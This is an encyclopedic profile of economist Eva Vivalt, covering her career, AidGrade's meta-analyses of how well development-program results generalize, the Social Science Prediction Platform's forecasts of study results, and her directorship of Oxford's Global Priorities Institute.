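# Eva Vivalt: career and research in development economics

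## From Berkeley to Toronto: education, posts and present roles

Eva Vivalt is a Canadian economist and an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. She trained in development economics, the study of poorer countries and of what raises living standards there. Much of her research examines how much the results of similar studies differ, whether anyone can predict them, and how officials use them. She founded AidGrade, an institute that collects and combines studies of aid programs, and co-founded the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that gathers predictions of study results. She is also a principal investigator of the OpenResearch study, a trial that paid 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years. Most of this work addresses how much a ministry or charity can learn from a good study of a program elsewhere when deciding whether to pay for that program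 itself.

An impact evaluation is any study that estimates what a program caused. Some are randomized controlled trials, which assign people, schools or villages by chance to a program or a comparison group. Because chance decides who gets the program, the groups start out alike on average, and researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the program, after allowing for chance variation. Other evaluations use a statistical substitute for random assignment, such as comparing families just below the income limit for a benefit with families just above it.

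The treatment effect is the difference a program makes to an outcome. Studies measure outcomes in different units, so economists often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcome varies from person to person:

standardized effect = (average with the program − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose tutoring raises test scores by 4 points in a district where the standard deviation is 20. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations. This conversion makes studies comparable, but it can make equal gains look different. The same 4 points would count as 0.4 standard deviations in a district where the standard deviation is 10, although pupils there learned no more.

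External validity is how far a result found in one place and time holds in another. Random assignment does not help establish it. A trial in Kenya may accurately measure a program's effect in the villages studied, but an official in India could still draw the wrong conclusion from it because the schools, wages and agency running the program are different there.

### From philosophy to the World Bank

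Vivalt came to economics from philosophy. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt* page, she earned a bachelor's degree at Dartmouth College in 2005, an MPhil at Oxford in 2007, and a master's (2010) and doctorate (2011) at the University of California, Berkeley. She writes in *Extended Bio* that she studied development studies at Oxford on a Commonwealth Scholarship and that her master's was in mathematics. Her doctorate was in economics, and her adviser was Edward Miguel, a development economist known for a trial of deworming drugs in Kenyan schools.

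She explained these choices in *How to add value in international development*, an early interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. She was working at the World Bank at the time. She was interested in "helping as much as I could", and partway through her philosophy degree she decided that philosophy was not her best way to do that. She then hesitated between physics, where she expected to be about average, and development, where she thought she had more to offer and where one person might help redirect the field's money and attention. The Oxford course mixed several disciplines, and she found there that she liked how economists reached their conclusions. When she entered the Berkeley program, she already wanted to be an activist but didn't yet know for what cause, and she planned to finish quickly and join the World Bank.

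She joined the Bank and stayed two years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Eva Vivalt* page. By her own account, she had hardly thought about the decision. She had spent one summer in the Bank's research division and had not understood that research and operations were "two very different worlds".

Vivalt started AidGrade during this period with a group she found in Washington, and she told 80,000 Hours that starting it was her most difficult career decision. AidGrade mainly produced meta-analyses, which use statistics to combine the results of several studies of the same question. This work carried little prestige. Researchers prefer to write the first paper on a topic because it gets them a better publication, and anyone who combines other people's results gets drawn into their disputes. Vivalt thought that AidGrade at least did not rule out academic research, and the database she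 built became the basis of her papers on external validity.

In the same interview, Vivalt outlined problems she went on to study. She argued that talented researchers often work on fashionable topics instead of pressing ones, and that some run many regressions and report only the one that comes out significant. She also said that officials have weak incentives to listen to researchers, since they can always find a self-described economist who supports their view. Her later biographies summarize these problems as "stumbling blocks" to evidence-based policy.

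### New York, Stanford, Canberra and Toronto

Vivalt then held a postdoctoral fellowship at New York University, starting in about 2013 if her two years at the Bank began straight after her doctorate. She was also a visiting assistant professor at Stanford. Her biographies don't link either post to a particular project, but both fall in the years when she was turning the AidGrade data into articles. An early one, on how treatment effects vary, came out in the *American Economic Review* in 2015.

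By 2019 she was a research fellow and lecturer (the Australian equivalent of an assistant professor) at the Australian National University's Research School of Economics in Canberra. According to the *Eva Vivalt* page from Metascience 2019, a conference on the study of science itself, she was building a platform for predictions of research results with the economist Stefano DellaVigna. She was also a principal investigator on the basic income trial of Y Combinator Research, later OpenResearch. The same page places her World Bank work in the Development Economics Research Group, and UNSW's *Assistant Professor Eva Vivalt* page, from the same Australian years, also lists experience with the UN Development Program. The three lines of research she is now known for were therefore all in progress before she moved to Canada.

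The University of Toronto appointed Vivalt assistant professor in 2020. Her main article on generalizing from impact evaluations came out that year in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, and two papers on how officials weigh evidence followed in the *Journal of Development Economics*, in 2023 and 2025. The university lists her fields as labour economics and development economics. The cash trials fit the first field because a central question in them is whether recipients work less.

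### Effective altruism and the Global Priorities Institute

Vivalt has long had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. 80,000 Hours is part of the movement, and Metascience 2019 listed effective altruism among her interests. She has also been a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.

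Vivalt did not fully endorse the view, common in the movement, that donors should concentrate on a very few outstanding charities. She told 80,000 Hours that AidGrade was uncomfortable recommending so few because, under great uncertainty, it is safer to spread the money, as investors do. This comparison is open to objection, since investors diversify because a large loss would hurt them personally, and a donor who only wants the greatest expected benefit has no such reason to accept a lower average benefit in exchange for less risk. Vivalt conceded that spreading donations may not matter much for a single donor, since individual choices balance out across donors, and that donations are already spread so widely that they could use more direction. She still disagreed about how sure anyone could be of the ranking.

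Vivalt took leave from Toronto to direct the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford that combined philosophy and economics. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry, it opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, and a commitment of another £2 million from two private donors. The entry lists two main areas of work: how to choose between causes, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further £2,065,000 for operating costs, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

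The founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, left the post in 2022. An acting director served until 2023, so Vivalt's term started that year. OxTalks, the university's calendar of talks, lists her as hosting economics seminars by January 2024, including one on reducing discrimination against transgender people in India. She was still director in May 2025, according to the EA Forum entry.

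In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt set out five aims. She argued most fully for keeping decision-making under uncertainty a priority, an aim that came directly from her work with AidGrade. In the early 2010s she had compiled estimates of the effects of bed nets, deworming drugs, cash transfers and other popular programs, hoping to name the best one for each outcome, and had found that the results varied a great deal. She reasoned that if effects are hard to predict in global development, which is well studied, they should be even harder to predict where there is less evidence, and people still have to make decisions.

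That inference is sensible, but it moves from one kind of uncertainty to another. In development economics, measured effects differ between settings, and a careful analyst can at least estimate by how much. For many questions about the far future, nobody has measured an effect at all.

Her second aim was for the institute to do more empirical research. Its economists had worked mostly on theory, and Vivalt thought that people trained in fields like development economics could test relevant hypotheses, such as those about forecasting or getting decision-makers to use evidence. Third, she wanted a loose network of economists at other universities, who would hear about funding and research opportunities and sometimes attend a workshop. Her fourth aim was to expand into psychology and look for useful contributions on AI. The last was to provide mentoring for students and early-career researchers,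 with outside mentors where that made sense. She planned to continue her own research and return to Toronto in the fall to teach.

Some of this clearly happened. The final publication list in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* includes 19 psychology papers, 17 of them from 2024 or 2025. It also includes a 2024 empirical article on making policymakers more sensitive to a program's impact, by Bell and Mattie Toma, one of the colleagues Vivalt had named in her plans. The predoctoral program in economics placed 14 people, at universities including Berkeley, MIT and Oxford. It is harder to tell how much of this record dates from her directorship, because the placements are undated and the list includes work that staff did before they arrived, including Vivalt's own 2020 article.

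The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, about two years after Vivalt took over. The institute gave no reason in its published history. The University of Toronto page still listed her as on leave that month.

### Statements on AI

Vivalt has said little in public about AI in general. Her clearest statement is in the plans for the institute, where she wrote that AI had "the potential to be highly consequential in the near future". That was her reason for asking whether the existing economics and philosophy teams could contribute to the discussion. She did not say which consequences she expected, or whether they would be good or bad.

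The institute later listed 13 entries by its philosophers under risks from AI, on topics such as human disempowerment and the design of AI agents that do not resist being shut down. It also listed five by its economists, including papers on economic growth and on using stock prices to assess AI-driven risk. Vivalt is not listed as an author of any of these. Her three listed papers are all about evidence and policy.

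Vivalt went slightly further in a few undated posts on the social network Bluesky, found in a third-party copy of her feed from February 2026. In one, she recalled hearing on a visit to New Orleans that people living near an advancing shoreline were pleased the water would be at their doorstep in ten years, and did not seem to think about year eleven. She asked whether this was an analogy for AI. The post most naturally reads as a worry that people welcome the early gains and ignore where the trend leads, but she put it as a question and attached no date or probability to it. Another post, about Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, concerns opportunity and speed rather than danger. In it, she compared the current moment to her time trading on price differences between cryptocurrency markets, when every minute felt extremely valuable.

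Two of her affiliations involve AI, but neither is evidence of a position on AI risk. One is with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, whose *Our Community* page describes a network of more than 180 researchers in 20 disciplines who study the social effects of powerful technologies. That group is far too broad to share one view. The other is with a research network on AI and policy at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European association of economists.

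### Posts in late 2026

Vivalt has been an assistant professor in the University of Toronto's economics department since 2020. J-PAL's page on her listed that rank in February 2026, with no mention of leave, and her entry in RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, still listed her in the department that May. She is also affiliated with the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute and Forward Society Lab.

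Vivalt is also an affiliated professor of the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a network of researchers who run randomized trials of anti-poverty programs. She is an affiliate of the Inclusive Economy Lab at the University of Chicago and of the Yale Research Initiative on Innovation and Scale, which studies what happens when a program that worked in a trial expands to many more people. J-PAL also lists her as a member of the CEPR network on AI. She describes herself as a principal investigator on three randomized trials of guaranteed income, which gives a chosen group of people regular cash with no conditions on its use.

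## AidGrade and whether results carry over to new places

According to AidGrade's *Who we are*, Vivalt had wanted since 2004 to identify the aid programs that do the most good. By the time she finished her doctorate, economists had evaluated many programs, but few people were combining the results. She gathered a team of economists from Berkeley and the World Bank, and AidGrade registered as a nonprofit in Washington on February 7, 2012.

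### Building the database

In an ordinary meta-analysis, a small team searches hundreds or thousands of papers, picks the relevant ones and publishes a combined estimate. Another team that wants to include different papers has to repeat the search, and readers can't easily see how much the choice of papers changed the answer. AidGrade's *Our meta-analyses* described a different plan, in which the group would record every evaluation that anyone might want to include, publish the data, and let users select papers with their own filters.

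AidGrade compared its work to building Wikipedia from scratch. It split the work into small tasks, such as finding studies and entering data, that people without a doctorate could do. More than 30 volunteers helped, most of them recent college graduates. The first dataset let users filter studies by over 60 characteristics. A Kickstarter campaign helped the group choose its first ten topics.

By 2014 the collection covered 20 types of program, including school meals, microfinance and rural electrification. Vivalt (2015) explained in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* that AidGrade mostly chose topics with enough studies to combine. It accepted any impact evaluation from outside developed countries, including working papers. Two people separately recorded each paper's results and details such as where the study took place, whether it was randomized, and who ran the program.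 A third settled disagreements.

Fewer than half of the papers on a given program shared a narrowly defined outcome, such as height in centimeters. Many also left out basic information about the setting or how the program was supposed to work. These omissions made expensive research less useful. In a guest post for the World Bank, Vivalt put the average cost of one of the Bank's impact evaluations at about $500,000.

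Vivalt won a 2015 Leamer-Rosenthal Prize, in the category for emerging researchers, for founding AidGrade. BITSS, a Berkeley initiative for transparency in social science, describes AidGrade's meta-analyses as open and "real-time".

AidGrade appears to be much less active now. Its website was still online in 2026, and AidGrade's *What we do* still describes its work in the present tense. But the data in Vivalt's papers date from 2012 to 2014, and most staff biographies other than hers seem to date from the mid-2010s. According to BITSS's *Data Aggregation*, AidGrade helped develop a standard format for describing studies that researchers at Berkeley and Northwestern University are using in a project to speed up meta-analysis with AI. Vivalt had hoped for something similar in 2018. Her own pilots could already extract a study's location and method automatically, but tables of results were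 much harder to process.

### The random-effects model

Anyone who combines studies has to make an assumption about what they measure. The simplest is that a program has the same true effect everywhere, and that results differ only because each study happened to sample different people. Vivalt used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect itself to differ between sites:

study's estimate = true effect at that site + sampling error

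true effect at that site = μ + the site's own departure from μ

Here μ (mu) is the average true effect across sites, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects. In the model, the true effects and the sampling errors usually both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

An analyst starts with each study's estimate and its standard error, which indicates the likely size of the sampling error. If the estimates vary no more than would be expected from their standard errors, τ is probably close to zero, but if they vary much more, the true effects probably differ. The analyst then uses μ and τ to predict the effect at a new site.

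Suppose, using invented numbers, that μ is 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome and τ is 0.2. Zero is then half a τ below the average, and about 69% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the program has about a 69% chance of a positive true effect at a new site. If τ were only 0.05, the chance would be about 98%. With bigger samples at the old sites, researchers could estimate μ and τ more precisely, but the true effects would still vary just as much.

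The model also shows how much to trust a single study. Meta-analysts often report I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain:

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

where σ is the typical standard error. With τ at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, I² is 80%. An analyst would then give a study's own estimate 80% of the weight and the overall average 20%, so a surprising estimate of 0.4 would shrink to 0.34. With σ at 0.2, I² drops to 50%, although the true effects vary just as much as before. In a post on her website, Vivalt argued for using τ² to judge whether results will carry over. It has a drawback of its own, since it depends on the outcome's units: a τ² for school enrollment can't be compared with one for body weight unless the analyst standardizes both.

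### How well results predicted one another

Vivalt spent about six years revising her main paper on this question, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020). The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended an early version in a 2014 post, *Everyone in development economics should read this paper*. The numbers changed between versions, so each one below comes from a particular version.

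The database held 15,024 estimates from 635 papers, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The central comparison used far fewer because it needed several papers on the same program and outcome, and took one result from each. In slides for a June 2019 talk, Vivalt (2019) counted 576 such results from 251 papers when she required at least three papers for each combination.

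Vivalt tested how well past studies predict a new one by leaving out one study at a time. In an example she gave Giving What We Can, there are six papers on how school meals affect attendance. She would combine five of them, check how well the combined estimate predicted the sixth, and repeat this for each paper. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us...?*, a post on her job-market paper, she reported a slope of 0.6 to 0.7 after correcting for noise in the predictions. This means that when the prediction was 0.1 higher, the left-out result was 0.06 to 0.07 higher on average. Past studies helped predict the next one, but individual results varied widely around the prediction.

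An early version of the paper included a more discouraging figure, a 32% chance that one positive and statistically significant result would be followed by another. According to the rest of the passage, as quoted in an EA Forum post, the next result had a 61% chance of being insignificant and a 7% chance of being significantly negative. These figures make programs look less reliable than they are. Many studies are too small to detect a modest effect, so a program can work equally well in two places but produce a significant result in only one.

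It is more useful to measure how often the sign was right. *Generalisability*, a chapter from an online guide to trial design, cites the published article's finding that, for the median combination of program and outcome, an inference from one study to a similar one would get the sign right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 2019 slides had put the figure at 67%, close to the invented example above.

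The typical size of the error is harder to summarize, because the answer depends on the statistic:

| Version | Measure | Error, relative to the mean or predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vivalt, 2015 article | Gap between a study and the mean of the others | Median 52%, average 311% |
| Wiblin and Harris, 2018 podcast | Median gap between the prediction and the next study | 99% |
| Vivalt, 2019 slides | Root-mean-square error | 215% |
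| *Generalisability*, on the 2020 article | Likely error of a naive prediction | About 249% |

A median error of 99% means that if the prediction is an improvement of 0.1, the next result is about as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 0.2 as inside it. The root-mean-square error is larger because it squares each error before averaging, so a few very bad predictions raise it a lot. Even in the invented example, where every true effect comes from one bell curve, the median error is 135% of the mean and the root-mean-square error is 200%. The 2015 figures are the least reliable because Vivalt calculated them in the studies' original units and mixed percentage points with ratios.

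All of these percentages also get very large when the average effect is close to zero. An official who expects a gain of 0.01 and gets a loss of 0.01 has the sign wrong and an error of 200%, but the mistake is small.

Some programs were much more predictable than others. In the 2019 slides, the sign was right at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrollment, and text-message reminders and attendance. (Conditional transfers pay families who meet a requirement, such as keeping a child in school.) For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, it was right only slightly more than half the time. Vivalt also sorted 57 combinations by average effect and by how much the true effects varied. Thirteen had a large average and high variation, and only one had a large average and low variation.

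### What explained the differences

The clearest pattern was that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or nonprofits, even after Vivalt controlled for sample size. In the 2019 slides the difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, or about half the average effect of 0.12 that she gave 80,000 Hours. This raises doubts about a common strategy in development, in which researchers test a small program with a nonprofit and hope that a government will expand it.

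Vivalt offered several explanations. Governments may find it harder to run a program well at scale, or nonprofits may put more effort into each recipient. A small program may start with the people who stand to gain most, so weaker results later would not mean it had failed. A large program can also change the market around it, as when loans help some shopkeepers take customers from others. Vivalt could not tell these explanations apart with her data because programs had not been randomly assigned to governments or nonprofits.

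Selective publication is another possibility, if researchers are more likely to write up pilots that succeed. Vivalt looked for this kind of bias and found surprisingly little, particularly in randomized trials, but evidence from another field is a reason to keep the possibility open. *Generalisability* also describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, with 126 trials by two American nudge units. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 in the units' trials. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap.

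Vivalt told 80,000 Hours that results from the same country did not predict each other to a statistically significant degree. Whether a study was randomized also made little difference. Variation within studies was a better predictor, since true effects tended to differ more between studies where individual estimates had larger standard deviations on average (a correlation of 0.54). This relationship was much noisier for a single study, so a researcher with one trial can't use it to tell how well the result will apply elsewhere.

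### Unlike programs under one name

The most serious objection to these results is that the studies may not have tested the same thing. Two conditional cash transfer programs can differ in the amount paid, the age of the children and the penalty for missing school. If an analyst groups them together, some of the variation in results comes from these differences. An official who knows the details of a proposed program could therefore predict its effect better than the averages suggest.

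In *The Generalizability Puzzle*, published in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster argue that officials should ask why a program worked and whether the same reason applies in the new place. Glennerster helped evaluate a program in rural India that gave parents lentils when they brought a child to be vaccinated. Full immunization was 39% near the camps with this incentive, compared with 6% in the comparison villages. Lentils might attract nobody elsewhere, but people in many countries put off preventive care, and studies of other health products show that small changes in cost can greatly affect demand. By this reasoning, the evidence for vaccination incentives is much broader than one trial.

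They start with the theory behind a program and check whether local conditions fit it. They then consider the evidence that people respond as the theory predicts, and whether anyone can deliver the program locally. They describe using the first two steps in Rwanda, where the government was interested in a Kenyan program that warned teenagers about the higher HIV rates of older men. In Kenya, pregnancies by older men had fallen by more than 60%. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew that older men were riskier, but that students greatly overestimated how many men had HIV. Accurate information might therefore have led to more unprotected sex, and J-PAL advised against trying the program.

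This example shows what a cheap local survey can add, but nobody ran the program in Rwanda, so the prediction was never tested. Bates and Glennerster also point to teaching matched to pupils' level. In Kenya, pupils learned more when schools grouped them by what they already knew, and in India and Chicago, tutoring helped children who had fallen behind. A meta-analysis could easily miss that connection if it grouped textbooks with desks and tutoring with something else. But Bates and Glennerster chose this example knowing how it turned out. A fair test would have to compare predictions from mechanisms with predictions from averages, both made before the results were known.

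Vivalt accepted part of the objection. She wrote in her job-market post that the programs were "somewhat heterogeneous", even apart from their settings, and that data on details such as the size of a cash transfer were generally too sparse to use. In the discussion under *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show...?*, a forum post by Robert Wiblin, she said she would welcome any model that explained more of the variation. Prediction depends on the variation a model leaves unexplained. For example, a conditional cash transfer can raise enrollment more easily from 75% than from 99%, so an analyst who knows the starting rate should be less surprised by the result.

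She doubted that mechanisms would solve the whole problem, because small details of implementation might matter more. If a result from Kenya doesn't even carry over well to the rest of Kenya, the cause may be something more local than culture or national income. She said she had no convincing evidence for this yet. She also worried that people who reason about mechanisms usually have one study in mind, often one with an unusually large effect. She distrusted most explanations that researchers come up with after a program has worked in one place and failed in another.

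Her data give only a rough idea of how much variation comes from grouping unlike programs. In the 2019 slides, she took the single study characteristic that best explained the results for each combination of program and outcome, then measured how much variation (τ²) remained. For conditional cash transfers and enrollment, with 36 results, τ² fell only from 0.0010 to 0.0008. For deworming and body weight, it fell by about two thirds, but some of that improvement is probably luck, because there were only nine results and the characteristic was chosen for its fit. She called the overall improvement modest in the slides and appreciable in the published abstract. Neither version can account for program details that the original papers didn't report.

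*From Local to Global* (2019), a study outside development aid, almost entirely avoids the problem of grouping unlike programs together. It examines how the sex of a family's children affects whether the parents have more children and whether they work, across many countries and years. The "treatment" has no budget, staff or design that could differ from place to place, yet its effects still varied considerably. Characteristics of the families and countries explained some of the variation. Differences between programs therefore can't be the only reason results vary, but the study doesn't measure how much they contribute to the variation in Vivalt's data.

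### The microcredit trials

The economist Rachael Meager was more optimistic that results carry over for microcredit, or small loans to poor households. In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019), she combined seven randomized trials with a model closely related to Vivalt's. She estimated that about 60% of the observed variation was sampling error, and concluded that the real differences between sites were smaller than Vivalt and others had suggested. Vivalt, in her 2019 slides, put the share from sampling error at only 9% across all the programs she studied.

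Meager had gone further in an earlier working paper, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015), saying that Vivalt failed to separate sampling error from real differences. That is a fair criticism of some of Vivalt's simpler statistics, such as the gap between each study and the mean, but not of the random-effects model in her 2019 slides, which does separate them. Meager's published article did not repeat the criticism in that form, and it listed a 2016 version of Vivalt's paper among the work bringing such models into economics.

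The two shares also conflict less than they seem to. Household business profits are erratic, so trials that measure them have a lot of sampling error. Sampling error then makes up a larger share of the variation, even if the true effects differ as much as they do for other programs. Meager found average effects of only around 5% of the comparison group's average, and possibly zero. When the average is that close to zero, the sign of the effect at a new site is hard to predict even if the sites are quite similar. An official could learn from the seven trials that microcredit is unlikely to transform household incomes, and still not know whether its effect in the next district would be slightly positive or negative.

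Meager judged the real variation to be moderate compared with the average effect, but Vivalt found that financial programs had some of the highest variation relative to the average in her data. Meager had better information on this one topic because she used the original household records, while Vivalt had only the published results. The records showed that loans had almost no effect on profits in households without business experience, and this result carried over better between sites than the result for households that already had a business. Those households, 27% of the total in the working paper, gained much more on average, but by amounts that differed widely between sites. Microeconomic Insights' *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit* states that this larger effect "does not generalize".

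Wiblin concluded from Vivalt's work that people should rely somewhat less on published trials and more on general knowledge and close familiarity with a particular problem. Vivalt thought researchers should run more trials but choose them carefully. If results carry over poorly, each new study can be worth more, especially for a program whose effect is very uncertain and might turn out better than the best alternative. She also wanted researchers to coordinate so that studies in different places measured the same outcomes, and to commit in advance to the subgroups they would compare.

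## Forecasting research results and how officials read evidence

If earlier studies predict the next result only loosely, an official has to rely partly on judgment. That judgment may draw on knowledge that no study has recorded, such as how a ministry operates. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk from her years in Australia, Vivalt described "a whole wealth of [hidden] information" behind people's decisions and beliefs. She and DellaVigna set out to collect it by asking people to predict studies' results.

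### The case for asking first

Vivalt wrote *Predict science to improve science* (*Science*, 2019) with DellaVigna and Devin Pope, economists who had studied expert forecasts together. The paper gave three reasons for collecting forecasts. The first is that forecasts show what a result adds to existing beliefs. Researchers judge a finding partly by how surprising it is, but they had no systematic record of what people believed beforehand, and almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. McKenzie and Miguel wrote in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* (2025) that they had both met this reaction. Critics say that of course giving people things makes them better off when a program works, and that it obviously left the deeper problems alone when it fails.

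Forecasts can also make a null result, an estimate that researchers can't distinguish from zero, more informative. If experts confidently expected a large gain, a precise estimate near zero should change their minds, and a journal has more reason to publish it. This only works if the estimate is precise. Miguel and co-authors found that housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect, or even a negative one, on some main outcomes. The estimates were typically below the forecasts but overlapped with them, so they were only modest evidence that the experts had been wrong.

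The third benefit is that forecasts can help researchers choose what to test. A team with ten ideas and money for three could drop those that nobody expects to work, but it might also drop the best option. When researchers in Sierra Leone compared three ways of structuring incentives for community health workers and their supervisors, the most successful one was not the one most forecasters had favored.

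### From a survey to a score

The Social Science Prediction Platform opened in 2020. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, a researcher writes a 5-to-15-minute survey that describes the study and asks for predictions. The researcher can send it to chosen experts, open it to the public, or do both. Some teams read the forecasts before the study begins, while they can still change the design, and others wait and compare them with the results.

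The Social Science Prediction Platform scores accuracy by dividing each forecast's error by the outcome's standard deviation at the start of the study. Its public leaderboard ranks forecasters on this measure only after they have made at least 10 numeric forecasts, across at least five studies, that can be checked against results.

The platform had trouble finding enough forecasters, so it set up a paid panel of academics and graduate students. A notice shared by DellaVigna (2025) offered panelists $400 a year, plus $300 for high accuracy. By early 2025, completed projects had a median of 79 forecasts, and more than 50 articles and working papers had used the data. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters*, the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post a study on the platform if the journal accepted its design before seeing results, and the Russell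 Sage and Sloan foundations agreed to invite new grantees to post theirs.

In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (2020), DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt tested whether the way a survey asks for a forecast affects the answer, using three studies that the same journal had provisionally accepted. They randomly varied the size of the reference values shown, whether people answered in raw units or standard deviations, whether they typed a number or moved a slider, and how wide the slider's bounds were. Most changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider had wider bounds. Some apparent optimism may therefore come from the answer format.

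### When to believe a positive result

Beliefs held before a study also affect how much anyone should trust its result. Suppose that researchers test many programs, that a share p of them really work, and that a trial detects a real effect with probability w, called its power. The significance level, a, is the chance that a useless program looks effective. Then:

share of significant findings that are false = a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + wp]

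In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 programs work, and trials have a power of 0.5 and a significance level of 5%. Trials detect 150 of the programs that work, and 35 of the 700 useless ones look effective by chance. So 35 of the 185 significant findings, or about 19%, are false, even though the significance level is 5%. If only a fifth of programs worked and power were 0.3, 40% of significant findings would be false.

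Applying this reasoning requires estimates of p and the likely size of effects. In *How Often Should We Believe Positive Results?*, World Bank economist Aidan Coville and Vivalt collected 125 experts' prior beliefs about development programs and used them to estimate how often studies give false positives, give false negatives or get the sign of an effect wrong, and how much they exaggerate effects. Exaggeration is a particular risk in small trials. If the true effect is 0.1 and the standard error is also 0.1, an estimate has to reach about 0.2, twice the true effect, to be statistically significant.

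Coville and Vivalt found that the large majority of the studies in their sample were generally credible, but this result depends on the experts' beliefs. If experts expect effects that are too large, trials look more powerful than they are, and the true share of false findings is higher than estimated. The formula also averages over all significant results, but *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution* points out that a result that only just passes the threshold deserves less confidence.

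### What 53,298 forecasts showed

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed all 100 projects posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024, which had received 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with available results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect.

These two findings are compatible. If three programs have true effects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and people predict 0.12, 0.20 and 0.28, every forecast is far too high but the ranking is correct. The forecasts would help a charity choose among the three programs, but could badly mislead it about whether the best one justified its cost.

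Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field didn't help. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), an earlier study of 208 experts, had found much the same: those with more citations, higher academic rank or expertise in the field were no more accurate. The average expert forecast in that study had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that most of them share, such as optimism.

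Most surprisingly, more confident forecasters on the platform were less accurate, whereas in the earlier study they were somewhat more accurate, especially among non-experts. Because the platform can follow individuals over time, Vivalt could trace this result to a group of overconfident forecasters, as she explained on Bluesky. Giving extra weight to confident answers would therefore make the combined forecast worse.

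Repeat users in general weren't more accurate than others either, though the motivated repeat forecasters on the panel were. People who predicted one study's results well tended to predict others well too, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters", people whose predictions were consistently good. The panel's members applied to join and may already have been better forecasters, so their success doesn't show that payment improves accuracy.

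DellaVigna and Vivalt also posted their own study on the platform. In *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, open until August 2025, they invited people to predict how accurate the platform's forecasters had been. Neither the original abstract nor the revised one reports how accurate those predictions were.

### Forecasts and statistical power

In a revision dated April 2026, DellaVigna and Vivalt showed how to use these findings to improve forecasts, and how to use the improved forecasts to design experiments. They gave more weight to accurate forecasters and shrank the combined forecast to correct for optimism.

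In a hypothetical example, two people predict effects of 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations, for a simple average of 0.20. The second person's past errors have been half as large, so an analyst who weights by the inverse of the squared error gives that forecast four times the weight, which lowers the average to 0.14. If past effects have typically been 70% of what people predicted, the analyst can scale the average down to a final forecast of about 0.10.

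At the usual standard of 80% power, a simple trial needs about 392 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.20, and about 1,568 to detect one of 0.10. A team that expected 0.20 and recruited 392 in each group would have only a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. If the team shrank its forecast in advance, it would know to recruit more people or give up the trial.

Forecasts can raise statistical power even if the budget is fixed. With 2,400 people split between three treatments and a comparison group, a trial has about a 41% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 in any one treatment. If the team drops the two treatments with the lowest forecasts, the chance rises to about 69% for the remaining one. But the team then learns nothing about the dropped treatments, so this is worthwhile only if the forecasts rank treatments well.

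### Doubts about the forecasts

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, was more pessimistic. Across five studies, 640 professional behavioral scientists had predicted experimental results. Their predictions were consistently no better than simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect, and were often worse. They also overestimated effects. This is a serious problem for relying on a single expert's unadjusted forecast. It is less of a problem for DellaVigna and Vivalt, who average many forecasts to reduce noise and then shrink them to reduce bias. Bowen's challenge will be fully answered only if adjusted forecasts beat the same simple rules on new studies.

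The platform's projects are also not a random sample of social science. Researchers decide whether to post their projects, and those who expect a surprising result have more reason to post. Forecasters choose which surveys to take, and panelists now supply many of the answers. The forecasters' accuracy may be a poor guide to how well officials or program staff would predict results, since these groups often know a setting better but rarely take part.

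Many of the 34 projects without results may be unfinished, since some trials take years. But if teams are slower to write up disappointing results, the missing effects are probably smaller than the ones DellaVigna and Vivalt observed, and forecasters are even more optimistic than they appear.

### Forecasts by AI models

Vivalt has since tested whether AI can forecast research results too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026, dated November 20), language models without web access read researchers' published plans for a study and predicted its results. She used only papers whose findings first appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. One question was how much a set of offers at an online shop would change the share of visitors who bought something.

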